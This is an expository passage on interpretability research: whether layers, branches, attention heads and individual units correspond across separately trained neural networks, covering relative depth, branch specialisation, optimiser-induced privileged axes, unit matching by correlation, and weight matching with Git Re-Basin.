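Each solution can be compared with a wider network that has a separate unit for every feature. If the narrow network has dropped $f_3$, one-to-one pairing gives two perfect matches. If it has kept all three features, the best pairing gives correlations of only 0.82 and 0.71. The network that lost a feature scores higher, so average matching scores are a poor guide to what a narrow layer has lost.

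### Relative depth

Every language model starts from token embeddings and ends with probabilities for the next token. Between these, a deeper model could perform a shallower model's steps in the same-numbered layers and use the remaining layers for something new, or it could spread the same steps over more layers. Layer 6 of a 12-layer model would correspond to layer 6 of a 24-layer model in the first case and to layer 12 in the second.

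Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared wide and deep image networks layer by layer, and Raghu and colleagues (2021) did the same for vision transformers and convolutional networks. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared two language models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's. If the larger model used its extra layers for new computation, some of them should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model. Instead, the predictions tended to be best between layers at the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model mostly takes smaller steps through the same kind of computation.

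The two Qwen models come from one developer, so similar training data might explain part of the agreement. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,048 texts from the internet and recorded every layer's activations at the last token. For each text at each layer, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar activations. They measured the similarity of two layers as the share of these ten texts that the layers have in common, averaged over all the texts.

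For an article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours. The average overlap expected by chance is about 0.05. Many of the shared neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so a feature for such endings may have been prominent in both layers. Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 shared six neighbours, but Llama's layers 10 and 30 shared none. Agreement between layers at corresponding depths was statistically significant for every pair of models.

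The correspondence is only roughly proportional. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so layer 10 of the Llama model is 31% of the way through and layer 20 of the Gemma model is 48%. Wolfram and Schein describe the shared progression as "stretched and squeezed" to fit each architecture. Both studies also compare whole layers, and two layers can match in overall geometry even when individual features sit elsewhere.

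#### Why a feature can shift by a few layers

Residual connections make a feature's exact layer less important. Suppose two neighbouring blocks add $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ to the stream. In the original order, the stream becomes $x + f(x) + g(x+f(x))$. If the blocks trade places, the result changes by

$$\big[f(x+g(x)) - f(x)\big] - \big[g(x+f(x)) - g(x)\big].$$

Each bracket measures how much one block's output affects the other's. When both effects are small, the order of the blocks hardly matters. Two good solutions can therefore have the same feature in different layers, although this symmetry is not exact, unlike that of reordering units. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which swapping neighbouring layers did little harm to language models, except at the beginning and end.

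A study of Llama 3.1 70B found that layers in the second half depended little on one another and mostly refined the prediction of the next token. Features there may move between layers more easily than features in the first half, where later layers build on earlier ones.

Individual components vary more than whole-layer comparisons suggest. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, searched the Pythia language models for attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps (two billion tokens). One curve of attention against training step explained 95% of the variation across all sizes and seeds.

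The heads' positions were much less regular. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, but little consistency overall. Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not test their effect on predictions, so some may do different jobs. Wilam's two code models are another exception to the relative-depth rule, because the share of grammar-specific units peaked much deeper in one than in the other.

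#### Convolution and attention

The architecture can also set a minimum depth for a feature. In a stack of $n$ convolutional layers with $k \times k$ filters that move one pixel at a time, a unit's activation depends on a patch of the image that is

$$1 + n(k-1)$$

pixels wide. With $3 \times 3$ filters, no unit can compare two marks 100 pixels apart before layer 50. Real networks shrink the image between layers, which brings the minimum down but does not remove it. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, and an attention head in its first layer can already combine any two of them. A feature that depends on distant parts of an image can therefore sit much earlier in a transformer, although training need not put it there.

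The two designs also differ from a fully connected network in how many units a feature needs. A convolutional channel applies the same filter everywhere, so one unit can detect an edge at any location. A fully connected layer that reads pixels needs separate units for an edge on the left and the same edge on the right. Comparing a convolutional network with a fully connected one would then match one unit with many, even though both detect the same edge.

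### Branches

#### AlexNet's two halves

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained the image classifier AlexNet on two graphics processors because one did not have enough memory (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). Each processor held half the units. Units in the second, fourth and fifth layers took input only from the half of the previous layer on their own processor, while units in the third layer took input from both halves.

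After training, the 48 first-layer filters on one GPU largely ignored colour, while the 48 on the other were largely specific to it. This division appeared in every run, regardless of the initial weights, but which GPU held the colour filters varied between runs.

Symmetry explains why it is random which processor gets the colour filters. In an ordinary layer, swapping any two units along with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. In AlexNet, moving one colour filter to the other half would disconnect it from the second-layer units that use it. A swap between halves preserves the output only if it exchanges the entire halves of the first two layers and rearranges the third layer's weights to match. Each colour filter therefore has an even chance of ending up on either processor, but the colour filters end up on the same one.

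Chance alone would almost never group filters this way. If a layer had exactly 48 colour filters and 48 colourless ones, dividing them in half at random would separate the two kinds completely with a probability of about $3\times10^{-28}$. AlexNet's separation was incomplete, but it recurred across runs, which also rules out chance.

AlexNet also has a normalisation step after each of its first two layers, which divides each unit's activation by an amount that depends on the units with neighbouring numbers. Reordering the units would change which ones are neighbours, and so change the output. The numbering within each half of the network is therefore less arbitrary than in most networks.

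#### Tests in other networks

Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that the colour division appeared consistently when they retrained AlexNet. It also appeared in other architectures with their first few layers split in two, and in networks trained on Places, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet.

Voss and colleagues suggest that specialisation comes from a feedback loop. Suppose one half of the first layer happens to start with slightly better colour filters. The second-layer units in that half can then build colour features more easily, and once they do, their gradients strengthen the colour filters that feed them. This resembles the way a unit's small early lead can grow during training. The researchers offer the feedback loop as an intuition and did not follow the process step by step.

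If that is right, the connections between colour features should be comparatively separate even in a network without branches. To check, Voss and colleagues took the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which are not split into branches, and used singular value decomposition to find the main patterns of connection between units. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. The results were similar for networks trained on ImageNet and on Places.

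This led to a prediction that more branches would also divide features by level of detail. In a small network with its first layer split into four branches, one branch had fine black-and-white features, one had medium-detail features that were mostly black-and-white, one had medium-detail colour features, and one had coarse colour features. Branches therefore seem to divide features into groups that the task already encourages.

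Specialisation also occurs in deeper layers. In one InceptionV1 layer with four parallel branches, a branch with 96 of the 480 units contains all 30 features related to curves. In the layer before, a branch with 32 of the 256 units contains all nine detectors that distinguish colour from black and white. Voss and colleagues put the odds of this happening by chance below one in $10^{20}$ for the curve features and one in $10^8$ for the colour detectors. They calculated these odds after noticing the patterns, so the figures overstate the evidence, though probably not by enough to matter for the curves.

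Filter size may partly explain why certain features form in these two branches, since both use $5\times5$ filters while their neighbours use smaller ones. Voss and colleagues argue that it cannot be the whole explanation, because the two layers hold similar features, yet one $5\times5$ branch specialises in colour and the other in curves.

Differences between branches can also make a feature's position more predictable. AlexNet's halves are identical in design, so features that form in one half in one run can form in the other half in another run. InceptionV1's branches are not interchangeable because they have different sizes and filters, so a group of features could end up in the same branch in every run. It is unclear whether curves do, because Voss and colleagues have carefully characterised only one curve branch.

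Not every branch specialises clearly. In AlexNet's later layers, Voss and colleagues saw dozens of small clusters instead of one division, and they could not be sure that these were more than noise. The 2022 paper *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* nevertheless reports that branch specialisation had appeared repeatedly over the previous decade, and uses it to make generative networks separate images into components such as the eyes and mouth.

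Like AlexNet's two branches, the attention heads in a layer have the same design, so training may reliably produce a head that attends to the previous token, but not always at the same head number. Comparisons between branched networks should therefore match the branches first, then the units inside them. Matching branches by number would mismatch them in about half of all pairs of AlexNets.

### Optimisers and the axes of the residual stream

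The architecture gives a transformer's residual stream no privileged axes, and plain gradient descent treats every rotation of the stream alike. Adam scales each weight separately. Its update for one weight is

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\hat m$ is a running average of that weight's gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\hat v$ equals its square, so every weight moves by about $\eta$ and only the sign of its gradient matters.

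Suppose the gradient for two weights is $(1, 0.1)$. Gradient descent moves almost entirely along the first axis, while Adam moves equally along both. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but the gradient becomes $(0.64, 0.78)$, and Adam again moves equally along both axes. In the original coordinates, this step goes along the first axis alone, 45 degrees away from Adam's step without the rotation.

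#### Evidence for preferred axes

Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large transformers have values up to 20 times larger than any other. If a feature's direction in the residual stream were random, each coordinate would carry a small part of it. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause of these large values in a 200-million-parameter model. Between 20 and 60 of its 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer.

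To measure the effect without choosing a threshold, they calculated the kurtosis of each activation vector's coordinates $x_1,\dots,x_d$:

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\right)^2}.$$

A vector pointing in a random direction has a kurtosis near 3, while a vector with only one nonzero coordinate has a kurtosis of about $d$, the number of coordinates, which is 1,280 here. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but it fell almost exactly to 3 after the researchers randomly rotated the same activations. High kurtosis therefore shows that some axes are special, though a value of 3 does not prove that none are.

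Elhage and colleagues then tested other explanations. LayerNorm treats the axes slightly differently from other directions, but a model with a rotation-invariant replacement had tails at least as heavy. Rounding might favour storing large and small features in separate coordinates, but rotating a trained model's weights changed its loss by much less than retraining with a new seed would.

The most informative experiment separated the coordinates of the stream from those in which the layers compute. In one model, every layer read from and wrote to the stream through the same fixed random rotation. The kurtosis was about 3 in the stream but high in the rotated coordinates that the layers used. In another model, every read and write had its own rotation, and only small tails appeared. Both models performed about as well as the original. The large coordinates therefore depend on many layers sharing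 the axes in which the program stores their weights, and the transformer can work well without these large coordinates.

Adam was the main remaining possible cause, but Elhage and colleagues did not train a model without it. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed around 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps, but it reached the same loss, so insufficient training cannot explain the difference.

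This is strong evidence that Adam causes the large coordinates, at least in a small model, but weaker evidence about features, because kurtosis does not show what a coordinate represents. Caples and Neuhaus mention early signs that learned features line up with the large coordinates, but list the exact mechanism as an open question. If most features lined up with axes, the streams of models trained from two seeds should differ mainly in the order and sign of their coordinates. McCann found an essentially random rotation instead. Both findings could hold if Adam makes a few axes special and leaves most of the stream without preferred directions.

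#### Optimisers that respect rotation

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, works out which common optimisers treat rotated copies of a model alike:

| Optimiser | How it scales the gradient | Respects rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | One step size for all weights | Yes |
| Scalar-Adam | One adaptive scale for all weights | Yes |
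| Muon | Sets every nonzero singular value to 1 | Yes |
| Shampoo | Multiplies by matrices built from past gradients | Yes |
| Adam, RMSProp | A separate scale for each weight | No |
| signSGD, Lion | Keeps only the sign for each weight | No |
| Adafactor | Scales from row and column averages of squared gradients | No |

Reordering the axes or flipping their signs reorders or flips Adam's updates in the same way. So even when Adam ties a feature to an axis, which axis it is still varies with the seed.

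Singh's experiments rotated the queries and keys inside attention heads, not the residual stream. The two small transformers in each pair started out computing the same function, with their heads in different coordinates, and then trained on addition modulo 47 with the same data in the same order. Other pairs differed only by a tiny disturbance, to show how far rounding errors might separate two models. After one step of Adam, the outputs of the rotated pairs differed about 10,000 times more than those of the disturbed pairs. Under gradient descent and scalar-Adam, rotation separated the models no more than the disturbance did.

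By the end of training with Adam, the product of query and key weights differed by 56% between the rotated twins. Rotating a head's coordinates cannot change this product, so the two models had learned different attention patterns. The choice of coordinates can therefore affect what a head learns as well as where it stores it. In a separate test on text, averaging two Adam-trained twins raised the loss by 0.052 nats, even after Singh had rotated one to match the other. With rotation-equivariant optimisers, the increase was essentially zero.

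Muon is the most widely used of the newer alternatives, and developers now train production-scale language models with it. If the averaged gradient of a weight matrix has the singular value decomposition $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon updates the weights by $-\eta\,UV^\top$. If a rotation $Q$ turns $M$ into $MQ = U\Sigma(V^\top Q)$, the update becomes $-\eta\,UV^\top Q$, so it rotates in the same way.

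Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* that Muon spreads information more evenly over perpendicular directions than Adam, in image classifiers and in language models with up to 354 million parameters. Their measure, effective rank, stays the same under rotation, so it can show that a layer uses more directions but not whether those directions align with the axes.

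Models trained with Muon may still have preferred axes. As *ARO* points out, developers often keep Adam-style updates for the embeddings and the final output matrix, and both connect directly to the residual stream. But these two matrices might have little effect on their own, since the activation tails were small when Elhage and colleagues gave every layer its own coordinates. Measuring the kurtosis of a Muon-trained model's residual stream, with and without Adam on the two matrices, would test whether they matter.

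## Matching units one by one across networks

A unit's index means nothing outside its own network, so researchers look for corresponding units by comparing what they respond to. The usual method correlates the activations of every unit in one network with those of every unit in another on the same inputs, then pairs units using these correlations. It finds many clear matches, but a unit without a good match may still represent something that both networks have learned.

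### From correlations to pairs

The first step is to run both networks on the same inputs and record every unit's activation. A language model gives one value per unit for each token, and a convolutional network gives one for each location in each image. If a unit of network A has activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a unit of network B has activations $y_1,\dots,y_n$, their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)(y_t-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2}}.$$

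The correlation between two units equals 1 if their activations always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if the activations have no linear relationship. Rescaling a unit doesn't change the correlation.

Suppose each network has three units, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

One way to choose pairs is to match each unit in A with the unit in B it correlates with most. A1 and A2 are then both matched with B1, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.8, and A3 is matched with B3, with a correlation of 0.7. The alternative is a one-to-one assignment that maximises the total correlation, as in the activation matching that Benzing and colleagues used. The best assignment is A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a total of 1.9. If A2 were matched with B1 instead, the total would be at most 1.6. A2 therefore scores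 only 0.3 in the one-to-one assignment, and its feature looks missing from B even though A2 has a correlation of 0.8 with B1.

A1 and A2 must also resemble each other. Two units that correlate with B1 at 0.9 and 0.8 have a correlation of at least

$$0.9\times0.8 - \sqrt{(1-0.9^2)(1-0.8^2)} \approx 0.46.$$

A probably splits across two units something that B represents mostly with one. B2 is the better candidate for a feature that only one network has, because its highest correlation with any unit of A is 0.3. A search from A to B would miss B2, so searching in both directions is worthwhile. A stricter rule accepts a pair only if each unit is the other's best partner. This keeps A1–B1 and A3–B3 and again leaves A2 unmatched.

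Whichever matching rule one uses, correlation can miss real matches and make others look closer than they are. It gives little weight to rare inputs. If one unit is active only on commas, and another responds equally to commas and to a symbol a tenth as common, their correlation is still about 0.95. A search for the highest correlation also misses a partner with the opposite sign, which can occur in models with SwiGLU units. Using absolute values would fix this. A search within one layer will also miss a feature that is in the next layer of the other network.

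### Four image classifiers

In the founding study of this kind, Li and colleagues applied both pairing rules to their four image classifiers, which were about equally accurate. The networks followed AlexNet's design but without its division into two halves, so that any grouping of features would come from training. The researchers computed correlations over all of ImageNet's validation images and compared only units in the same layer.

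In the first layer, best-partner correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Good matches became much rarer in deeper layers:

| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Correlation could have missed nonlinear relationships between units, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much information one unit's activation gives about another's, whether or not the relationship is linear. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

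For most units, particularly those with strong matches, the two pairing rules gave the same partner. Where the partners differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match, as with A2. This fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that two networks can use different numbers of units for the same subspace. When they clustered units by correlation, they also found groups with more units from one network than the other. In the second layer, for example, four units in one network and three in the other responded to green objects.

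#### Predicting one unit from several

If networks divide the same information differently, a few units of one should together predict a unit of the other. To test this, the researchers trained a linear map $W$ from one network's activations $X$ to the other's activations $Y$, minimising

$$\lVert Y - WX\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}|.$$

The second term penalises nonzero weights, so a larger $\lambda$ forces the map to use fewer units. A map with one nonzero weight per row would be close to a one-to-one match, while a dense map would mean each feature is spread over much of the layer.

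In the first layer, the prediction error was 0.170 without a penalty and 0.172 with $\lambda = 10^{-3}$, even though that penalty made most weights zero. With a somewhat stronger penalty, the error was 0.235, and the map used an average of 4.7 units to predict each unit. In the second layer, it used an average of 2.5 units, and the error rose only from 0.372 to 0.392. Li and colleagues conclude that in these layers, some features are held by single units and others are spread over a few.

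The evidence is better for the first layer than for the second. The strongest penalty, which should leave almost no useful weights, gave an error of about 0.5 in every layer. Relative to that baseline, the unpenalised map explained about two thirds of the variation in the first layer but only about a quarter in the second. So although small groups of units predicted the second layer almost as well as the whole layer did, neither predicted it well.

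Predictions for the three deeper layers were so poor that Li and colleagues drew no strong conclusions from them. The networks may represent different things in those layers, but the maps may also have trained badly. In the fourth layer, the error was 0.478 without a penalty and 0.423 with a light one. The unpenalised map could have used the same weights as the penalised one, so its higher error points to a problem with the fitting.

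Even units that detect the same thing can differ greatly in how strongly they activate. A second-layer unit for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar units in two others averaged about 27. In the fourth network, no such unit was among the eight most active.

### Universal units in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues applied best-partner matching to language models, using five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and compared each unit with units in every layer of the other models. Storing the activations of two GPT-2 medium models would take about 80 terabytes at four bytes per value. They avoided this by keeping only running totals of each unit's activations, their squares, and the product of activations for each pair of units. These totals are enough to calculate every correlation.

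#### The rotated baseline

With 98,304 candidates to choose from, the best correlation will be well above zero even when no unit truly corresponds. Two models can also represent the same information without placing it in matching units. The researchers therefore multiplied the activations of each layer in the second model by a random matrix, which is approximately a rotation, and searched again among the resulting directions. If $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation between unit $i$ and unit $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with rotated direction $j$, the excess correlation is

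$$\varrho_i = \frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big),$$

averaged over the four other models. A unit whose best partner has a correlation of 0.7 gets an excess of 0.55 if the best rotated direction reaches 0.15, but only 0.1 if it reaches 0.6. In the second case, the other model has the information, but its unit axes do little better than arbitrary directions.

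Gurnee and colleagues called a unit universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5:

| Model | MLP units | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.23% |

The count for GPT-2 medium was 1,253 units, or 1.27%, slightly more than the paper's percentage. A unit's best correlation was similar in each of the four other models. The highest and lowest differed by only 0.049 on average, so a poor match was rarely due to one seed.

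The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the share of units that pass it depends heavily on where it is set. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on the five GPT-2 small models with 5 million tokens. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.33% of units passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% passed 0.5 and 2.41% passed 0.6. Their 5.71% is higher than the earlier 4.16%, but the two studies used different methods. Nandan, Chou and colleagues compared the models pair by pair and then averaged the shares, while Gurnee and colleagues averaged each unit's correlations before applying the threshold.

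Universal units are also fairly stable within a run. Over 80% of them remained universal between the checkpoints that Nandan and colleagues examined, and over 90% did in the last two layers.

#### Properties and depth

Universal units are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of detectors for specific features. They tend to have large weights and strongly negative biases. In other units, the inputs to the nonlinearity are usually close to normally distributed, which is more typical of a mixture of many features.

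Many universal units fall into recognisable families. Some respond to one word or part of a word, and there were units for 18 of the 26 letters. Others respond to the previous token, a grammatical category, a topic or the token's place in the text. The families tend to appear at particular depths. In GPT-2 medium, single-word units were mostly in the first two layers, and previous-token units were most common in layers 4 to 6.

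In all five GPT-2 medium models, from about halfway through the network, more and more units raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years. Near the end, units that lower the probability of such a set become much more common. This change occurred at similar depths in each model, which agrees with the finding that best partners tend to be at similar depths. The researchers calculated these effects from the weights, so the result doesn't depend on correlations between activations.

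Many universal units have near duplicates in the same model. For example, GPT-2 medium has 105 units that respond to the marker at the start of a text. If the other model has only one such unit, best-partner matching can still count all 105 as universal, while one-to-one matching would leave 104 without a suitable partner. Few of the apparent duplicates have nearly identical weights, so they may agree on common inputs and differ on rare ones.

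#### Removing the matched units

Nandan and colleagues also tested whether universal units matter more than others by setting the universal units' outputs to zero. This changed the model's predictions substantially, and universal units in the first layer had a disproportionately large effect. The researchers report that removing all the other units changed the predictions very little, which would mean that a model can lose about 95% of its MLP units almost without harm. That result is surprising enough to need replication before anyone treats unmatched units as unimportant.

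### Larger models have more matches but a smaller share

The three shares in Gurnee and colleagues' study left it unclear whether universal units become rarer as models grow. GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M both had smaller shares than GPT-2 small, but Pythia-160M has as many units as GPT-2 small. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, examined language models with up to about 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They counted pairs of MLP units that were each other's best partners, at any depth.

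Most of their comparisons were between different model families, which often split text into different tokens. To align the tokens, the researchers divided the text only where both models had a token boundary and averaged each unit's activation over each piece. In both language and vision models, the number of matched pairs grew as $N^\alpha$, where $N$ is the number of units and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7.

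The cleanest comparison uses two seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, with the same amount of training:

| Model | Units | Matched pairs | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of units grows 32-fold but the number of matched pairs grows only tenfold. The share of units matched in Pythia-160M is much higher than the 1.26% Gurnee and colleagues reported, because two units can be mutual best partners without reaching a minimum correlation.

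Without a minimum correlation, a mutual match could easily arise by chance. If the correlations between two sets of $n$ units were independent random numbers, any given pair would have the highest value in its row and column with probability $1/(2n-1)$. There are $n^2$ pairs, so about $n/2$ of them would match. Real correlations are not independent, and chance matches were far rarer than this. Untrained Pythia models had between 51 and 143 matched pairs. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled one trained model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the other's inputs, only about 20 to 100 pairs remained.

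The number of matches can peak early in training and then fall. In Pythia-410M it reached 9,770 after 1,000 steps, fell to 3,787 by step 10,000 and settled near 5,200 from step 25,000. Pythia-160M also had an early peak. The cause of these early peaks is unclear, but matches between partly trained models can evidently disappear later in training.

#### Why the share might fall

Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share as competition for units. Their model ranks features by importance, with the feature at rank $r$ worth $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta>1$. A network chooses how cleanly to isolate each feature in a single unit. The isolation $s_r$ is the ratio of the feature's signal to interference from other features, and the network maximises

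$$\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. Extra isolation should be worth the same for every feature that gets any, so $w_r/(1+s_r)$ is constant and

$$1+s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}$$

up to a cutoff rank $r_0$. Adding up the isolation gives a total proportional to $r_0^\beta$. Since the budget is proportional to $N$, the number of well-isolated features grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, which is slower than the number of units. An exponent of 0.68, the value for the Pythia seeds, would require $\beta \approx 1.47$. Without an independent measurement of $\beta$, this agreement is only a weak test of the explanation.

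The model also predicts that matched units become more selective as networks grow, and several indirect measures support this. One test measured how well two units in Pythia-6.9B, both of which respond to JavaScript, could pick out JavaScript functions from code in several languages. The matched unit had an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1, while the unmatched unit scored only 0.09. The test compared only these two units.

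### Why an unmatched feature may still be there

Isolation has a simple connection to correlation. Suppose a unit in each network carries the same feature with signal-to-interference ratio $s$, and the interference in the two networks is unrelated. Their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

The correlation is 0.5 if the signal and the interference are equally strong, but only 0.2 if the interference is four times as strong, even though both units carry the feature. Unit matching can therefore miss a shared feature because of superposition.

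Features can also escape detection without any interference from outside the group. Suppose A has a separate unit for each of four independent features of equal variance, $a_1$ to $a_4$. B mixes them as follows, ignoring its nonlinearity:

$$\begin{aligned} b_1 &= \tfrac12(a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4), & b_2 &= \tfrac12(a_1+a_2-a_3-a_4),\\ b_3 &= \tfrac12(a_1-a_2+a_3-a_4), & b_4 &= \tfrac12(a_1-a_2-a_3+a_4). \end{aligned}$$

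Every correlation between a unit of A and a unit of B is 0.5 or $-0.5$, so no pair exceeds a threshold of 0.5. Yet B contains all four features exactly. For instance, $a_1 = \tfrac12(b_1+b_2+b_3+b_4)$. If B spread each feature evenly over 100 units, the correlations would be 0.1 in absolute value, and B would still contain every feature.

Excess correlation makes such features even harder to detect, because its baseline allows for rotation. If B's layer were a random rotation of A's, every unit's excess would be close to zero even though the two layers held identical information. The 1–5% of units that Gurnee and colleagues call universal therefore represent features that reappear in single units, and the other 95–99% could include features that the models share but arrange differently. Comparisons that ignore rotation, or that look for learned directions instead of units, can find some of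 these.

Gurnee and colleagues take the low share as evidence that single units are the wrong basis for describing most of a network's behaviour. Arora and colleagues' grammar experiment suggests a narrower conclusion, since about 200 units were enough to explain a task in one model. Units could be a good basis for describing each network separately even if few of them have close counterparts in other networks.

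### Attention heads in the Pythia seeds

An attention head produces a pattern of weights between tokens instead of a single activation, so researchers often match heads by a score for one kind of behaviour. For heads that attend to the previous token, Trott used the average share of attention a head gives from each token to the one before it, leaving out the first token of the sentence. A score of 1 would mean that the head always puts all its attention on the previous token.

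When these heads emerged in training varied much less across seeds than which layer they were in. Trott also compared the curves of each model's highest score over training. Their average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size with different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed the behaviour slightly earlier and more strongly.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word. "Lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", so a useful head should attend from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. They measured this attention at 154 checkpoints in each of the nine seeds of Pythia-14M, which has six layers with four heads each.

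In every seed, attention increased most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the rest. In the original Pythia-14M, the two main candidates were both in layer 3, and disabling them reduced the model's ability to distinguish meanings more than disabling other heads in that layer did.

Trott found the same division between layers 3 and 4 for previous-token heads, but the two results may not be independent. Both studies used the same nine models. The clarifying word in the test sentences came immediately before the noun, so a previous-token head would score highly on both measures.

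Rivière and Trott separated the two kinds of behaviour in the original model by inserting words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two candidate heads still attended to "friendly", while the other attended mainly to "of". The sentences without the inserted words could not distinguish the two heads, so matching heads by their scores on those sentences could pair one network's previous-token head with another's more specialised head.

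The initial weights may not be the only cause of the layer differences. Rivière and Trott say the seeds were trained on the same sequence of tokens, but *PolyPythias* describes runs with different data orders.

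## Aligning the weights of whole networks

Activation matching scores each pair of units separately, while averaging two networks' weights tests all the pairs at once. If the networks differ only in the order of their units, undoing the reordering should remove the loss barrier, as it does in the two-unit example. If the alignment is good, any remaining barrier shows how far the aligned networks are from being interchangeable.

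Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent would generally pass this test. In Ainsworth and colleagues' informal version, most of the solutions that training finds belong to one set, and suitable reorderings remove the barrier between any two members. If the conjecture holds, training from a new seed would mostly lead to another copy of the same low-loss region. The conjecture covers only solutions that training finds, and Ainsworth and colleagues constructed others that no reordering can connect. Entezari and colleagues also proved a version for two-layer networks with random, untrained weights, according to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), but trained networks are a harder case.

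### How weight matching works

Weight matching compares only the networks' weights, so it needs no data. It looks for the reordering of network B that brings its weights closest to those of network A. Reordering doesn't change the sum of B's squared weights, so the closest reordering is also the one with the largest dot product with A's weights. Ignoring biases, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\langle W_i^A,\;P_i W_i^B P_{i-1}^\top\big\rangle, \qquad P_0 = P_L = I,$$

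where $\langle X,Y\rangle$ multiplies the matching entries of two matrices and adds the products.

Each hidden layer's permutation appears in two terms, so the best order for layer 3 depends on the orders of layers 2 and 4. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best set of permutations is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Their method, Git Re-Basin, approximates the solution one layer at a time:

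1. Start with B's units in their original order.
2. Choose a hidden layer $i$ and keep the order of every other layer fixed. Compute the similarity of each unit in A to each unit in B:

$$C = W_i^A P_{i-1}(W_i^B)^\top + (W_{i+1}^A)^\top P_{i+1} W_{i+1}^B.$$

3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total similarity. This is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly.
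4. Do the same for the other hidden layers, in random order, and repeat until nothing changes.

Entry $C_{jk}$ is the dot product of the two units' incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. No step lowers the total, and there are finitely many orderings, so the search always stops, though not always at the best solution. In the experiments it took between seconds and a few minutes.

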